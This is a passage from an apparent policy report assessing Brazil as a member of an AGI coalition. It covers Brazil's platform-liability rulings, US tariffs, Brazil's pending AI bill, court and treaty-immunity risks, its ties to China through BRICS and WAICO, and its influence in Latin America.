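### Platform liability since 2025

The Supreme Court changed the general rules on 26 June 2025, when it ruled by eight votes to three that article 19 was partly unconstitutional, according to Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. Platforms had been liable for users' posts only if they ignored a court order. They can now be liable if they ignore a complaint about illegal content, although claims about damage to someone's honor still need a court order. They must also act on their own initiative against the mass spread of very serious material, such as incitement to terrorism, attacks on democracy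 or child sexual abuse. The old rule still applies to private messages and email.

ARTIGO 19 (2025), a free-expression group that took part in the court's hearings, interpreted the result as a set of separate liability regimes. The worry is that a company facing a possible lawsuit will remove lawful posts to be safe.

The court clarified its ruling in June 2026. *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026), from Stanford's platform-law database WILMap, says the justices expressly ruled out strict liability, so a platform is not automatically liable for every illegal post. The rules apply from 5 August 2025, with exceptions for continuing acts, and platforms got 60 days to set up the required systems. They must keep a representative in Brazil with authority to answer to judges and regulators. Jornal de Brasília's *STF aprova ajustes em tese sobre Marco Civil da Internet* (2026) adds that the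 stricter regime can apply to lawsuits already under way.

The court will hold a further judgment on 16 December 2026 on the rules that oblige platforms to remove criminal content unprompted, according to Jornal de Brasília's *STF marca julgamento sobre responsabilidade de big techs para 16/12* (2026). Brazil's main rules for platforms therefore come piecemeal from judges. WILMap expects Congress to rewrite article 19 eventually, but companies' duties in 2028 are still unknown.

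### Washington's response

The Trump administration drew the X case into a much larger dispute with Brazil. In a letter to Lula on 9 July 2025, Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods and complained about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and secret "censorship orders" to American platforms. Reuters' *Brazil files WTO request for consultation over US tariffs* (2025) notes that the tariff had many exemptions. On 30 July the US Treasury sanctioned Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law meant for human-rights abusers and corrupt officials. The sanctions froze any American assets he had and barred Americans from dealing with him.

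The pressure did not stop the Supreme Court from sentencing Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison six weeks later. The Treasury removed Moraes from its sanctions list in December 2025, and Washington also reversed the 50 percent tariff, according to IntelliNews' *Brazil launches WTO challenge against Trump’s "unjustified" tariffs*.

A slower trade investigation has lasted longer. It falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened it on 15 July 2025, complaining among other things that Brazil might be punishing American companies that refused to censor political speech. USTR (2026) ruled against Brazil on 1 June 2026 on six grounds, one of them digital trade and electronic payments. The payments complaint is largely about Pix, an instant-payment system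 run by Brazil's central bank that competes with American card companies. The other grounds include ethanol, deforestation and intellectual property, so it's hard to say how much of the penalty is for digital policy.

The penalty is a 25 percent tariff that took effect on 22 July 2026, according to EY's *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Ward's *US finalizes tariff hike on Brazilian imports, exempts notable products* (2026) reports that many key goods are exempt. Brazil also faces a 12.5 percent duty from a separate investigation into goods made with forced labor. That duty affects 19 countries in the Americas, not only Brazil, according to AS/COA's *How Do New Section 301 Tariffs Impact Latin America?*

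The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the U.S. Trade Representative that it preferred negotiated reforms to broad tariffs. But Brazil has also given Washington grounds for complaint. Covington's *Results of US Section 301 Investigation into Brazil* (2026) mentions Brazil's leading role at a March 2026 World Trade Organization (WTO) conference in opposing an American push for a multi-year extension of the ban on customs duties on digital transmissions.

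Brazil challenged both new tariffs at the WTO on 27 July 2026, calling them unilateral and discriminatory (Schandert, *Brazil tells WTO U.S. tariffs are discriminatory*, 2026). Its 2025 complaint had produced no result. Washington agreed to talks then but argued that the tariffs were a matter of national security, tied to an emergency over trade deficits (Brasil de Fato, *U.S. accepts Brazil’s WTO request but cites ‘national security’ to justify tariffs*, 2025). The argument was odd because the United States has a trade surplus with Brazil. IntelliNews reports that Lula's officials think Washington cannot dismiss the new complaint in the same way.

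Brazil may gain little from its WTO complaint about the US tariffs, even if the complaint is right. *Brazil initiates dispute over additional duties imposed by US* (Raja, 2026) explains that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a settlement, after which Brazil could ask for a panel of judges. That period ended in late September. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the losing side can appeal and leave the case undecided indefinitely.

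The dispute is still growing in December 2026. On 25 November the United States proposed an extra 10 percent tariff on finished Brazilian aircraft and a new duty on sugar. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said the aim was "to help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The sugar duty would be between 44 and 60 cents a kilogram on imports above the quota. Brazil calls it unacceptable, and the public can comment until 30 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026).

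An AGI coalition would bring the Brazilian and American governments into one organization. A Brazilian minister who proposed joining would have to explain why the country should depend on the United States for access to AI when Washington imposes tariffs on Brazil partly because of its digital rules. American officials would ask why they should share AGI with a country whose judges have ordered American companies to block accounts. Brazil's G20 seat and rare earths have little bearing on either question.

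### The AI bill

Brazil has no general law on AI. The Senate passed the main bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that he wanted an agreement with the Senate before a vote (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July the leadership postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). There has been no sign of a vote since. If the Chamber does not act before the new Congress sits in February, the bill survives, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills that come from the Senate. The right-leaning Chamber elected in October would then take it up.

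The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. It has separate rules for general-purpose systems, meaning those that can do many different tasks, and for generative ones. Developers would have to assess the risks of such a system before release. If they found a "systemic" risk, which the bill defines broadly as a potential for significant harm to fundamental rights, they would also have to:

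- document their tests and the risks they could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected training data, and publish a summary of it;
- provide technical documentation and instructions that others can understand.

Developers would also have to pay the owners of copyrighted works used in training. The maximum fine is R$50 million per violation or 2 percent of the company's revenue in Brazil.

The bill's rules concern paperwork and rights. It sets no limit on computing power, requires no license for a large training run, and, unlike an AGI treaty, does not mention loss of control over an AI system as a separate danger. It also exempts systems built and used solely for national defense, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Under the Senate's text, a coalition could probably train a model in a Brazilian data center and not face most of the law until it released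 the model.

The bill hardly conflicts with Forethought's plan, because the bill governs what AI systems may do to Brazilians and the plan governs who may build the most powerful ones. The copyright rule is the most likely source of conflict, since a project that had already trained on most of the internet could not easily undo that training. The Chamber may still change the bill.

### What could come before a Brazilian judge

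Suppose Brazil joined an AGI project, its citizens used the project's models, and one of the data centers was in Ceará. Four kinds of dispute seem likely enough to plan for.

Access is closest to the X case. During an election campaign, a judge might order the project to stop its model from producing fake videos of a candidate or to cut off a user, and might block the model nationwide if the project refused. Startupi notes that the electoral court has already set strict requirements on AI for the 2026 campaign. The project's directors could not sensibly hold a vote on such an order within two hours.

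Under article 11, a Brazilian court could claim the right to see records from a data center in Brazil that processed questions from users in Germany, because part of the processing took place on Brazilian soil. German or American law might forbid handing those records over. Judges blocked WhatsApp in Brazil because the company did not hand over messages, which it said it could not read because they were encrypted. If no single country could decrypt the project's weights, as Forethought proposes, the project would likewise be technically unable to obey some orders.

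Liability is harder to predict, because the 2025 ruling concerns posts written by users, and a model's own answers do not fit that description well. A Brazilian harmed by the model would need someone to sue, and the court's treatment of Starlink shows that a judge may look beyond the company at fault for someone to pay. If the project refused to pay, a judge might be tempted to freeze the Brazilian accounts of a corporate shareholder, perhaps a company like Google or Microsoft. That would stretch the doctrine, because Musk controlled both X and Starlink, while no minority shareholder would control the project. But a company's lawyers would raise the possibility before it invested.

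Court orders about the machines themselves are the most dangerous. A court could order the police to seize servers as evidence, or forbid the operator to shut down a system that hospitals relied on. Either order could interfere with the kill switches that other coalition members were counting on.

### Would a treaty with immunities settle it?

International organizations usually solve this problem by treaty. The host country agrees that its courts will not hear cases against the organization and that its police will not enter the premises or seize the archives without permission. Brazil has long accepted such terms for the United Nations.

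Brazilian courts have upheld limits that international agreements place on Brazil's own authorities, which is probably the most reassuring evidence a coalition could find. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue an international organization in Brazil if a treaty in force there grants it immunity, unless the organization waives that immunity. In 2020 it ruled that Brazil's audit court could not inspect Itaipu, the dam Brazil shares with Paraguay, except on terms agreed between the two countries. Brazil has also agreed to protect American technology, under a 2019 agreement that lets the United States control access to the areas of the Alcântara launch center where American rocket parts are kept. Brazil's Congress had refused to approve an earlier version, signed in 2000, which opponents attacked as a surrender of sovereignty.

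Immunity would normally protect the organization and its staff, but not the private companies that ran its data centers or sold access to its models, unless the treaty named them. Most treaties in Brazil have the same rank as ordinary statutes, so a later law can override them and the Supreme Court can strike them down as unconstitutional. The constitution also guarantees everyone access to a court, so a judge might hesitate to apply an immunity that left an injured citizen with no way to seek redress.

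UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. Brazil commanded the mission's military force and knows this history well. An AGI project could do harm on a larger scale, so its treaty would need a claims body that hears people in their own country and language and pays them quickly.

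Disputes between members could go to arbitration, which Brazil has generally accepted between states. But it has never brought into force a treaty that lets foreign investors sue it before an international tribunal, so it would probably refuse to give the project's corporate shareholders that right.

A workable agreement might leave election rules, consumer protection and criminal law to national courts, and put model weights, shutdown controls and inspections outside their jurisdiction. These would be hard to separate, since a nationwide block on a model is both a consumer measure and a shutdown. But the agreement would give a Brazilian judge much clearer instructions than Moraes had in 2024.

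### Where X is a poor guide

X was a private company whose politically active owner wanted the fight, or at least did little to avoid it, whereas an AGI project would belong to governments. Brazil would have helped write the project's rules if it joined early enough, and its diplomats could raise a complaint with the other members long before a court tried to serve an order. Most governments also dislike open defiance of a partner's Supreme Court, whatever they think of the ruling.

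Moraes wrote that Musk behaved like a "supranational entity" immune to the laws of each country. An intergovernmental project would ask for that same status. The immunity would be lawful if it came from a treaty that Brazil's Congress had approved, but Brazilian opponents would probably describe it in similar terms.

Lula's government could not promise how the judges would react, because Brazilian presidents have no say over court orders. Moraes did not need Lula's permission to suspend X. Governments in all countries with independent courts face the same limit. American federal judges regularly block their own government's policies, so a data center in Texas would carry a similar risk.

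The balance of power would also be different. Brazil's courts won against X partly because the country could do without it, as Brazilians had other social networks to use during the 39-day suspension. The anthropologist David Nemer told a Brazilian broadcaster that Brazil generates the second-most data on X of any country, which made it too good a market for Musk to lose. If an AGI project held a monopoly on the best models, blocking it would hurt Brazil's hospitals and companies more than it hurt the project, and the judge would know that.

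## BRICS, the China-led AI organization and the question of trust

American officials who dislike Brazil's court orders also dislike its ties to China and the rest of BRICS. Since late 2024, Lula's government has signed two AI memoranda with China, adopted a statement on AI with the other BRICS countries, and helped found WAICO, the China-led AI organization. Governments running an AGI coalition would want to know what Brazil has promised and whether it could keep their secrets while working with Beijing.

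### What the BRICS leaders wrote about AI

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025. On 6 July, at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of its eleven members adopted a joint declaration with 126 commitments and a separate declaration on AI. According to D'Auria, in *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, an article on the Brazilian presidency's BRICS website, AI governance had never been prominent on the group's agenda before. The leaders called for rules that uphold "our shared values", a phrase that overstates how much members as different as Brazil and Iran have in common.

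The declaration's statements on AGI matter most for an allied project. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, an analysis by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa for Data Privacy Brasil, reports that the leaders expressed concern about AGI. They also wanted AI research and policy spread fairly among several centers of power, with countries of the Global South taking the lead. A monopoly in which the United States held 52 percent of the votes would be nearly the opposite. But the declaration has no legal force, and India and the United Arab Emirates, which also adopted it, joined Pax Silica within eight months.

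Rodrigues and colleagues compare the declaration with one published in June 2025 by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. No country belongs to both the coalition and BRICS. All nine of Forethought's proposed founders were members of the coalition, so the comparison is a fair guide to how far Brazil's position was from theirs.

Both groups want the UN to play a central part in governing AI, though the BRICS leaders did not explain how that would work. They differ most over who else should take part. The Freedom Online governments want to include companies, engineers and campaigners, and they name the forums where this should happen. BRICS treats AI governance mainly as a matter between states, although Brazil tried to include civil society during its presidency. The Freedom Online governments put human rights first, while the BRICS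 leaders put digital sovereignty and economic development first. The Freedom Online governments also want companies to assess risks and check their own conduct against UN principles on business and human rights. On disinformation, BRICS wants public institutions to monitor and correct false content, while the Freedom Online governments worry more about governments restricting speech.

China hardly needed to persuade Brazil on this last point, since Brazil's own judges had suspended X the year before. Brazil's internet conferences suggest that it is closer to the Freedom Online side on civil society. Washington is no longer in a good position to hold the difference against Brazil, because the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States was leaving the Freedom Online Coalition.

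### The memoranda with Beijing

The bilateral agreements have attracted less attention than WAICO, but they involve more actual work. Brazil and China signed the first, which covers courses, workshops and academic visits, during Xi Jinping's visit to Brasília in November 2024. Brazil's industry ministry signed the second with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, during Lula's state visit to China in May 2025. Brasil de Fato's *China-Brazil AI agreement reinforces joint researches and infrastructure development* lists the second agreement's five areas as infrastructure, training and exchanges, experience with applications and platforms, AI security risks, and professional skills.

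Much of that is ordinary diplomatic filler, but two items are more substantial. The governments proposed a joint AI laboratory and agreed to work together on training large language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The agreement runs for three years, with the first automatic renewal in May 2028.

Brazil's motives seem to be mostly industrial. Márcio Elias, the industry ministry official who signed, told Brasil de Fato that he wanted AI on the factory floor and that Brazil could learn from China's productivity. Lula said Brazil wanted everything China could share, and that "share" was the right word.

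By July 2026 the Brazilian and Chinese governments were also talking more about cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). The planned Rio computing center, with Huawei and iFlytek, is the largest project so far, which makes it the best starting point for assessing concerns about Brazil's links to China.

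### What WAICO is, so far

China proposed the organization in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three main functions: harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. Forum Macao also lists joint research and wider access to AI.

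TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil as founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, the latter including Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members.

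Neither the Chinese ministry nor the RCC mentions any obligations for members, such as limits on the size of training runs, inspections or rules on exporting technology. WAICO members may have to pay dues and grant its staff some immunities, but that is a guess based on how international organizations usually work.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with fourteen other AI bodies and agreements shortly before the signing. Most of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one is at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They scored each case on the emphasis it gives to five themes. Sovereignty, development and openness count as positive and rights and safety as negative, so the possible range runs from −2 to +3:

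| Body or agreement | Who can join | Score |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | any state | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | members only | +2.0 |
| UN panel and dialogue | any state | 0.0 |
| OECD AI Principles | states judged capable | −1.0 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | states that share its values | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 |

On this account, WAICO is distinctive because it combines open membership with a development agenda and sets no conditions on an applicant's political system. The scores depend on the coders' judgment and, for WAICO, on speeches and plans, which are usually broader than law. They still show why Brazil's government, which wants both open membership and a development agenda, would feel comfortable there.

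Guey and colleagues also scored each body on its institutional structure, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point out of five. The signing has since produced a founding agreement and a list of members. Funding, decision-making and daily administration are harder to settle. In November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was still working to get the organization up and running, according to Xinhua.

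### Who has ratified

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported. Russia soon followed, with Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signing a decree accepting it, according to *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 18 November 2026).

There is no sign that Brazil has done the same. A decree is not enough in Brazil, because Congress must also approve the treaty. Until Brazil ratifies, its duties are limited. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and joining a second AI organization would not obviously do that.

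### Brazil's own explanation

In its public note, the foreign ministry said the new body stands for using AI in a beneficial, safe, ethical, reliable and human-oriented way (quoted in Farinelli 2026, *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*). Almost any AI organization would claim the same, so this does not explain why Brazil chose this one.

The government's position that Brazil should engage with every initiative without depending on any better explains why it signed on to WAICO. Signing had very little downside. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which must have made the decision easier to reconcile with Lula's preference for the UN.

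Brazil's representative in Shanghai was Esther Dweck, the minister for public management and innovation, whose ministry runs the federal government's digital services. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers. The choice of minister is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Brazil seeing WAICO more as a source of useful technology than as a geopolitical bloc.

Brazilian specialists gave a similar answer. In Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), Ettore Arpini urged Brazil to treat AI as a geopolitical and economic advantage rather than one more industry to regulate. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira wants Brazil to build its own infrastructure and said it must also keep sovereignty over its data. Xinhua has an obvious interest in presenting membership as an opportunity, but Brazil's own public news service carried the same remarks.

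### Did Brazil reject Pax Silica?

Brazil probably did not refuse to join, because there is no evidence that anybody asked it to. Correio do Brasil ran an Agência Brasil story under a headline about a rejection. IstoÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) ran the same story under a headline about Brazil challenging the American vision, and NovoEste's headline only named the two groups. None of these versions of the story reports an invitation or a refusal.

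Neither government has announced an invitation to Brazil, though Washington usually publicizes them. It left India out of the founding group in December 2025, but its ambassador in New Delhi told the press in January that an invitation was coming, and India signed in February. The closest known case of Brazil turning down such an offer is the critical minerals proposal, which was a separate, bilateral deal.

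So the headlines are weak evidence that Brazil would refuse an AGI coalition, and equally weak evidence that Washington would refuse Brazil.

### States with a foot in both groups

India and the UAE show that BRICS membership does not rule out American trust. It is worth looking at what that trust cost them.

India was easy to trust despite its BRICS membership because it regards China as a military threat. Its troops have fought Chinese soldiers on their shared border, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and it kept Huawei out of its 5G trials the next year. Brazil has no such quarrel with China and has let Huawei into its network, so India's example does not apply very well.

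The UAE is a closer match, since it also does a great deal of business with both powers. G42, the country's leading AI company, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But Emirati telecoms companies kept using Huawei equipment, and American worries about this helped to stall a planned sale of F-35 fighters. Washington therefore trusted the UAE only in part, letting it buy advanced chips for a company that had cut its Chinese ties but withholding the F-35 while Huawei remained in the national network. By July 2026 Washington had loosened its chip restrictions further, after the UAE gave support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

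Central Asia may offer an even closer precedent. One state from the region appears to have joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all signed the WAICO agreement. Turkmenistan, the region's only other state, is officially neutral and rarely joins international groups. Unless it was the state that joined Pax Silica, one government signed up with both the United States and China within a month.

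None of these governments has asked to hold part of an AGI system's weights, a request that would have to meet a much higher standard than supply-chain cooperation. But their examples suggest that what matters is which Chinese ties Brazil would have to cut, and in which buildings. Removing Chinese equipment from one new data center would be fairly easy, but canceling the Rio center would publicly humiliate Lula, who announced it during his re-election campaign.

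### Would secrets leak through Brazil?

People who distrust Brazil tend to conflate three worries: that secrets would leak, that Brazil would owe China legal duties incompatible with coalition membership, and that it would never commit to the coalition. Leaks are the most serious worry because the project might have to guard the world's most dangerous technology.

Brazil's present cooperation with China poses little risk in itself, because knowledge flows mostly toward Brazil, and Brazilian researchers in a joint laboratory can't leak what they don't know. The risk would grow if the same researchers, universities or networks began to handle the coalition's work. Brazil has relatively few specialists who can train large models, so some of those working with iFlytek would be natural candidates for a coalition research center. Training methods are also easier to steal than weights, because an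 engineer can memorize the important ideas.

Brazil's record in catching spies is mixed. Russian intelligence spent years creating false Brazilian identities for its officers, taking advantage of lax birth registration. One of them, Sergey Cherkasov, posed as a Brazilian and won an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Dutch officials turned him back in 2022, and Brazil jailed him. The federal police then searched the records and identified at least nine such officers, which was a considerable success but came late. Brazil refused a US request to extradite Cherkasov.

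The civilian intelligence agency, ABIN, has had worse problems. The federal police accused its officials of using phone-tracking software against Jair Bolsonaro's opponents while he was president, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted its former head, Alexandre Ramagem, in the coup case. A coalition would reasonably hesitate to rely on ABIN to vet staff. It could ask to do its own vetting, but Brazilians would not welcome American investigators looking into the lives of their scientists. They remember learning in 2013 that the US National Security Agency had spied on Petrobras and on President Dilma Rousseff, who called off a state visit in response.

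However, Brazil and the United States have had an agreement on protecting classified military information since 2015. That agreement and the separate 5G network for official use are standard tools for this kind of problem, and they would help.

How much this matters depends on what Brazil would hold. A government with a board seat and some shares would see papers about budgets, releases and perhaps safety incidents. Beijing would like to read these, but it could not build anything from them. If Brazil held one fragment of the model's weights, that fragment would be useless without the others. If Brazil wanted to host a data center running the full model, or a laboratory doing frontier research, the worry seems to me strong enough to justify refusing until the site, its suppliers and its staff have no connection with the Chinese projects. The coalition could give Brazil a board seat years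 before allowing it to host either.

### Incompatible promises

The second worry looks smaller on inspection, because Brazil has promised China so little.

| Document | Force for Brazil today | Possible clash with an allied project |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | none in law | spreads AI research among several powers, where the project wants a monopoly |
| China memorandum, May 2025 | political commitment, renewing every three years | joint laboratory and joint training of models |
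| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | signed, awaiting Congress | common technical standards, support for open source |

Open source is the most interesting of these, because a project that kept its weights secret would conflict with WAICO's promotion of publishing them. But supporting open-source software in general does not oblige a country to publish any particular model, and the American government has also encouraged open models. Standards could cause more friction over time if WAICO's members wrote AI security rules that differed from the coalition's and Brazilian companies had to choose between them.

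Joint training would conflict with Forethought's plan only if it used more than 10^27 operations, which neither the Rio center nor the planned Brazilian supercomputer is likely to reach on its own. The restriction would matter if Chinese partners trained a much larger model in China and Brazilian engineers took part. Brazil could rule out such participation with a one-sentence commitment.

The more awkward duties would come from the United States and the coalition. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. If the Rio center uses them, Brazil may already be in a dispute with Washington before any coalition exists. A coalition that cut off AI trade with countries refusing its terms would also force Brazil to abandon its memorandum with China. The coalition could avoid this conflict by letting members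 keep existing civilian projects below the threshold.

Washington could easily test Brazil's trustworthiness by inviting it to sign the San Francisco Declaration, as India and the UAE have done. If Brazil refused to make even that limited promise to protect sensitive technology, the coalition would learn much more from the refusal than from Brazil's signature on the WAICO agreement.

### Hedging

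The third worry is that Brazil would join the coalition without really committing to it. Silva calls the WAICO membership a hedge, and the word fits most of what Brazil has signed. Brazil joins groups that require little of it and avoids those that would limit its options. In a serious quarrel between the coalition and China, Brazil would probably abstain, call for dialogue and keep selling soybeans. More than 70 percent of its soybean exports go to China, so Beijing could easily threaten to buy less.

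Trade with China does not by itself make a country unreliable. China is also Australia's largest customer, and when it restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020, Australia did not change its policy. But Australia could rely on its alliance with the United States, which Brazil does not have.

This worry is real but limited, because Brazil's position is more predictable than that of some allies, and as an ordinary member it would rarely have enough votes to decide anything. Brazil's hedging would do the most damage if the project had to act within days, for instance to shut down a dangerous system in another country, and needed Brazil's agreement or its territory. A coalition could leave such decisions to a smaller group, though Brazil would then question the value of its seat.

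Brazil also hedges partly because it fears that Washington may cut off its access, which is a good reason to keep a Chinese supplier. The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 strengthened that reason. If a coalition gave Brazil access that no single member could revoke, Brazil would have less need for a Chinese supplier and might gradually give it up. This is not certain, since Brazil kept its ties to both sides when relations with Washington were much better.

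### Could Brazil help to bring in China?

One reply to all three worries is that limits on dangerous AI will not hold unless China accepts them, so an allied project needs a member that Beijing listens to. On this view, Brazil's ties to China are a reason to admit it, as long as it keeps China out of the project's laboratory.

Brazil's place in BRICS and WAICO could be useful to the coalition. Brazil chaired the summit at which China and Russia signed a text expressing concern about AGI, and it has a place in WAICO from the beginning, while the rules are still undecided. WAICO would discuss the safety of the largest models only if someone raised the subject, and Brazil could do so without appearing to speak for the United States.

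But the objection that Washington and Beijing don't need a go-between still stands. TNW reported in July 2026 that the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump. Britain, one of the closest American allies, got China to sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Brazil also signed. And Brazil's joint efforts with China have not always looked neutral to other countries. In May 2024 Celso Amorim and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, issued a six-point proposal for ending the war in Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky called it destructive, and it failed.

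Brazil might be more useful later, if the two powers agreed to limit training runs. They would then need dozens of other governments to accept the same limits and let inspectors into data centers in their countries, and many of those governments belong to BRICS or WAICO. Indonesia or Kazakhstan would listen to Brazil on this more readily than to the United States, particularly if Brazil had accepted inspections first.

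Brazil could act as a bridge to China without joining the allied project, and it might do so better from outside, because a shareholder in an American-led AGI monopoly would struggle to present itself as a disinterested friend of the Global South. The case for admitting Brazil as a bridge is strongest if membership gives it a real say over the limits, because it could then tell other governments that it had helped write the rules it was asking them to accept.

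## How much legitimacy Brazil could lend in Latin America

Brazil could lend an AGI project legitimacy in Latin America only if, by joining, it changed what the region's governments, publics or AI researchers thought of the project. The effect on governments is the easiest to judge, because several have already had to decide whether to join an American-led AI group that did not include Brazil.

### Six governments joined without Brazil

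On 26 June 2026 Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a group Brazil has stayed out of. Together they have a little under 90 million people, fewer than half as many as Brazil. But two of them, Argentina and Paraguay, founded Brazil's main regional organization, the Mercosur trade bloc, with Brazil and Uruguay in 1991.

Washington can recruit in Latin America without Brazil's help. If Brazil's neighbors followed its lead on technology, at least some of them would have waited for it before joining.

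It is much less clear that the six were endorsing an American right to govern AI. Their reasons seem to have been mostly commercial. Argentina joined as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, according to Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026). The Salvadoran outlet Dinero reported that El Salvador's ambassador in Washington, Milena Mayorga, described membership as recognition of her country's progress in putting public services online and hoped to attract more investment and technical talent.

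*Dependencia consciente* (Amigo, 2026), an analysis for the Chilean think tank AthenaLab, assumes, probably correctly, that Chile wanted surer access to the best American models. Chile did not get it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, so users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else abroad until Washington allowed general use again on 1 July. Chile signed during the suspension.

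Amigo still thinks membership is worthwhile, but wants Chile to protect itself against another suspension by asking Pax Silica for advance notice, negotiating its own guarantee of access with Washington, and assessing Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 without ruling them out beforehand.

Fear may also have played a part. In March 2026 Trump hosted twelve conservative leaders at his golf club in Florida for the Shield of the Americas summit, and left out Brazil, Mexico and Colombia, which together have more than half of the region's people. Richard Feinberg, who helped the Clinton administration organize the first Summit of the Americas in 1994, thinks some guests came defensively. His example is Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, who had reason to worry about tariffs or worse. Panama joined Pax Silica less than four months later. Nobody has shown that fear was why Panama joined, but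 attending a summit to avoid punishment is weak evidence that a government sees the host as legitimate.

Governments also change, and new ones can sign agreements quickly. José Antonio Kast became president of Chile on 11 March 2026. The next day Chile and the United States signed a declaration on critical minerals, according to DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026). Most of South America has moved to the right in the past two years, and it could move back. Argentina holds its next presidential election in October 2027.

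### Who is left to persuade?

Brazil would add support among governments only if some of them would join an AGI project with Brazil but not without it, and there don't seem to be many. Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Colombia have governments friendly to Washington and would probably decide on an American invitation on its merits, whether or not Brazil joined. Mexico is big enough to matter, but it sends about four fifths of its exports to the United States and has never looked to Brazil for guidance. The government most likely to follow Brazil is Uruguay's, which is center-left and a Mercosur partner, but the country has only about 3.5 million people.

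Brazil's membership might matter more later. A left-wing president in Buenos Aires or Santiago who inherited an AGI agreement would find it easier to keep if Brazil had also signed, because opponents could not as easily call it a deal among Trump's friends. This is probably the best argument for Brazil's value among governments, but it depends on Brazil itself staying in the coalition. Jair Bolsonaro's government left UNASUR, the union of South American states, in 2019 and suspended Brazil's participation in CELAC, the forum of Latin American and Caribbean states, in 2020. Lula rejoined both in 2023.

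### "Leader without followers"

The political scientist Andrés Malamud gave the skeptical view its best-known form in 2011. He argued that Brazil was gaining recognition as a power from the rest of the world while failing to get support from its own region. His evidence was what the neighbors did when Brazil wanted something from them:

- Brazil campaigned for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council with Germany, India and Japan. Argentina, Mexico and Colombia joined the group of countries that opposed new permanent seats.
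- In 2005 Brazil put up a candidate to lead the World Trade Organization. Uruguay had its own candidate, who lasted longer in the race than Brazil's did.
- In the same year Brazil's candidate for the presidency of the Inter-American Development Bank lost to a Colombian.

Fourteen years later, Stuenkel reaches much the same judgment for several reasons. Brazil has about half of South America's people and output, but it has been reluctant to pay for things its neighbors would value, such as infrastructure or a joint effort against organized crime. It has resisted regional institutions strong enough to limit its sovereignty. Argentina, Chile and Venezuela have been wary of Brazilian dominance even when their presidents got on well with Brazil's. China now offers much of the trade and investment that a regional leader might have provided.

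Two recent events in Venezuela fit this account. Lula refused to recognize the result of the country's 2024 election, which was widely seen as fraudulent, but Stuenkel finds that his refusal had no measurable effect there. An American commando raid did have an effect in January 2026, when it seized President Nicolás Maduro over Lula's protests.

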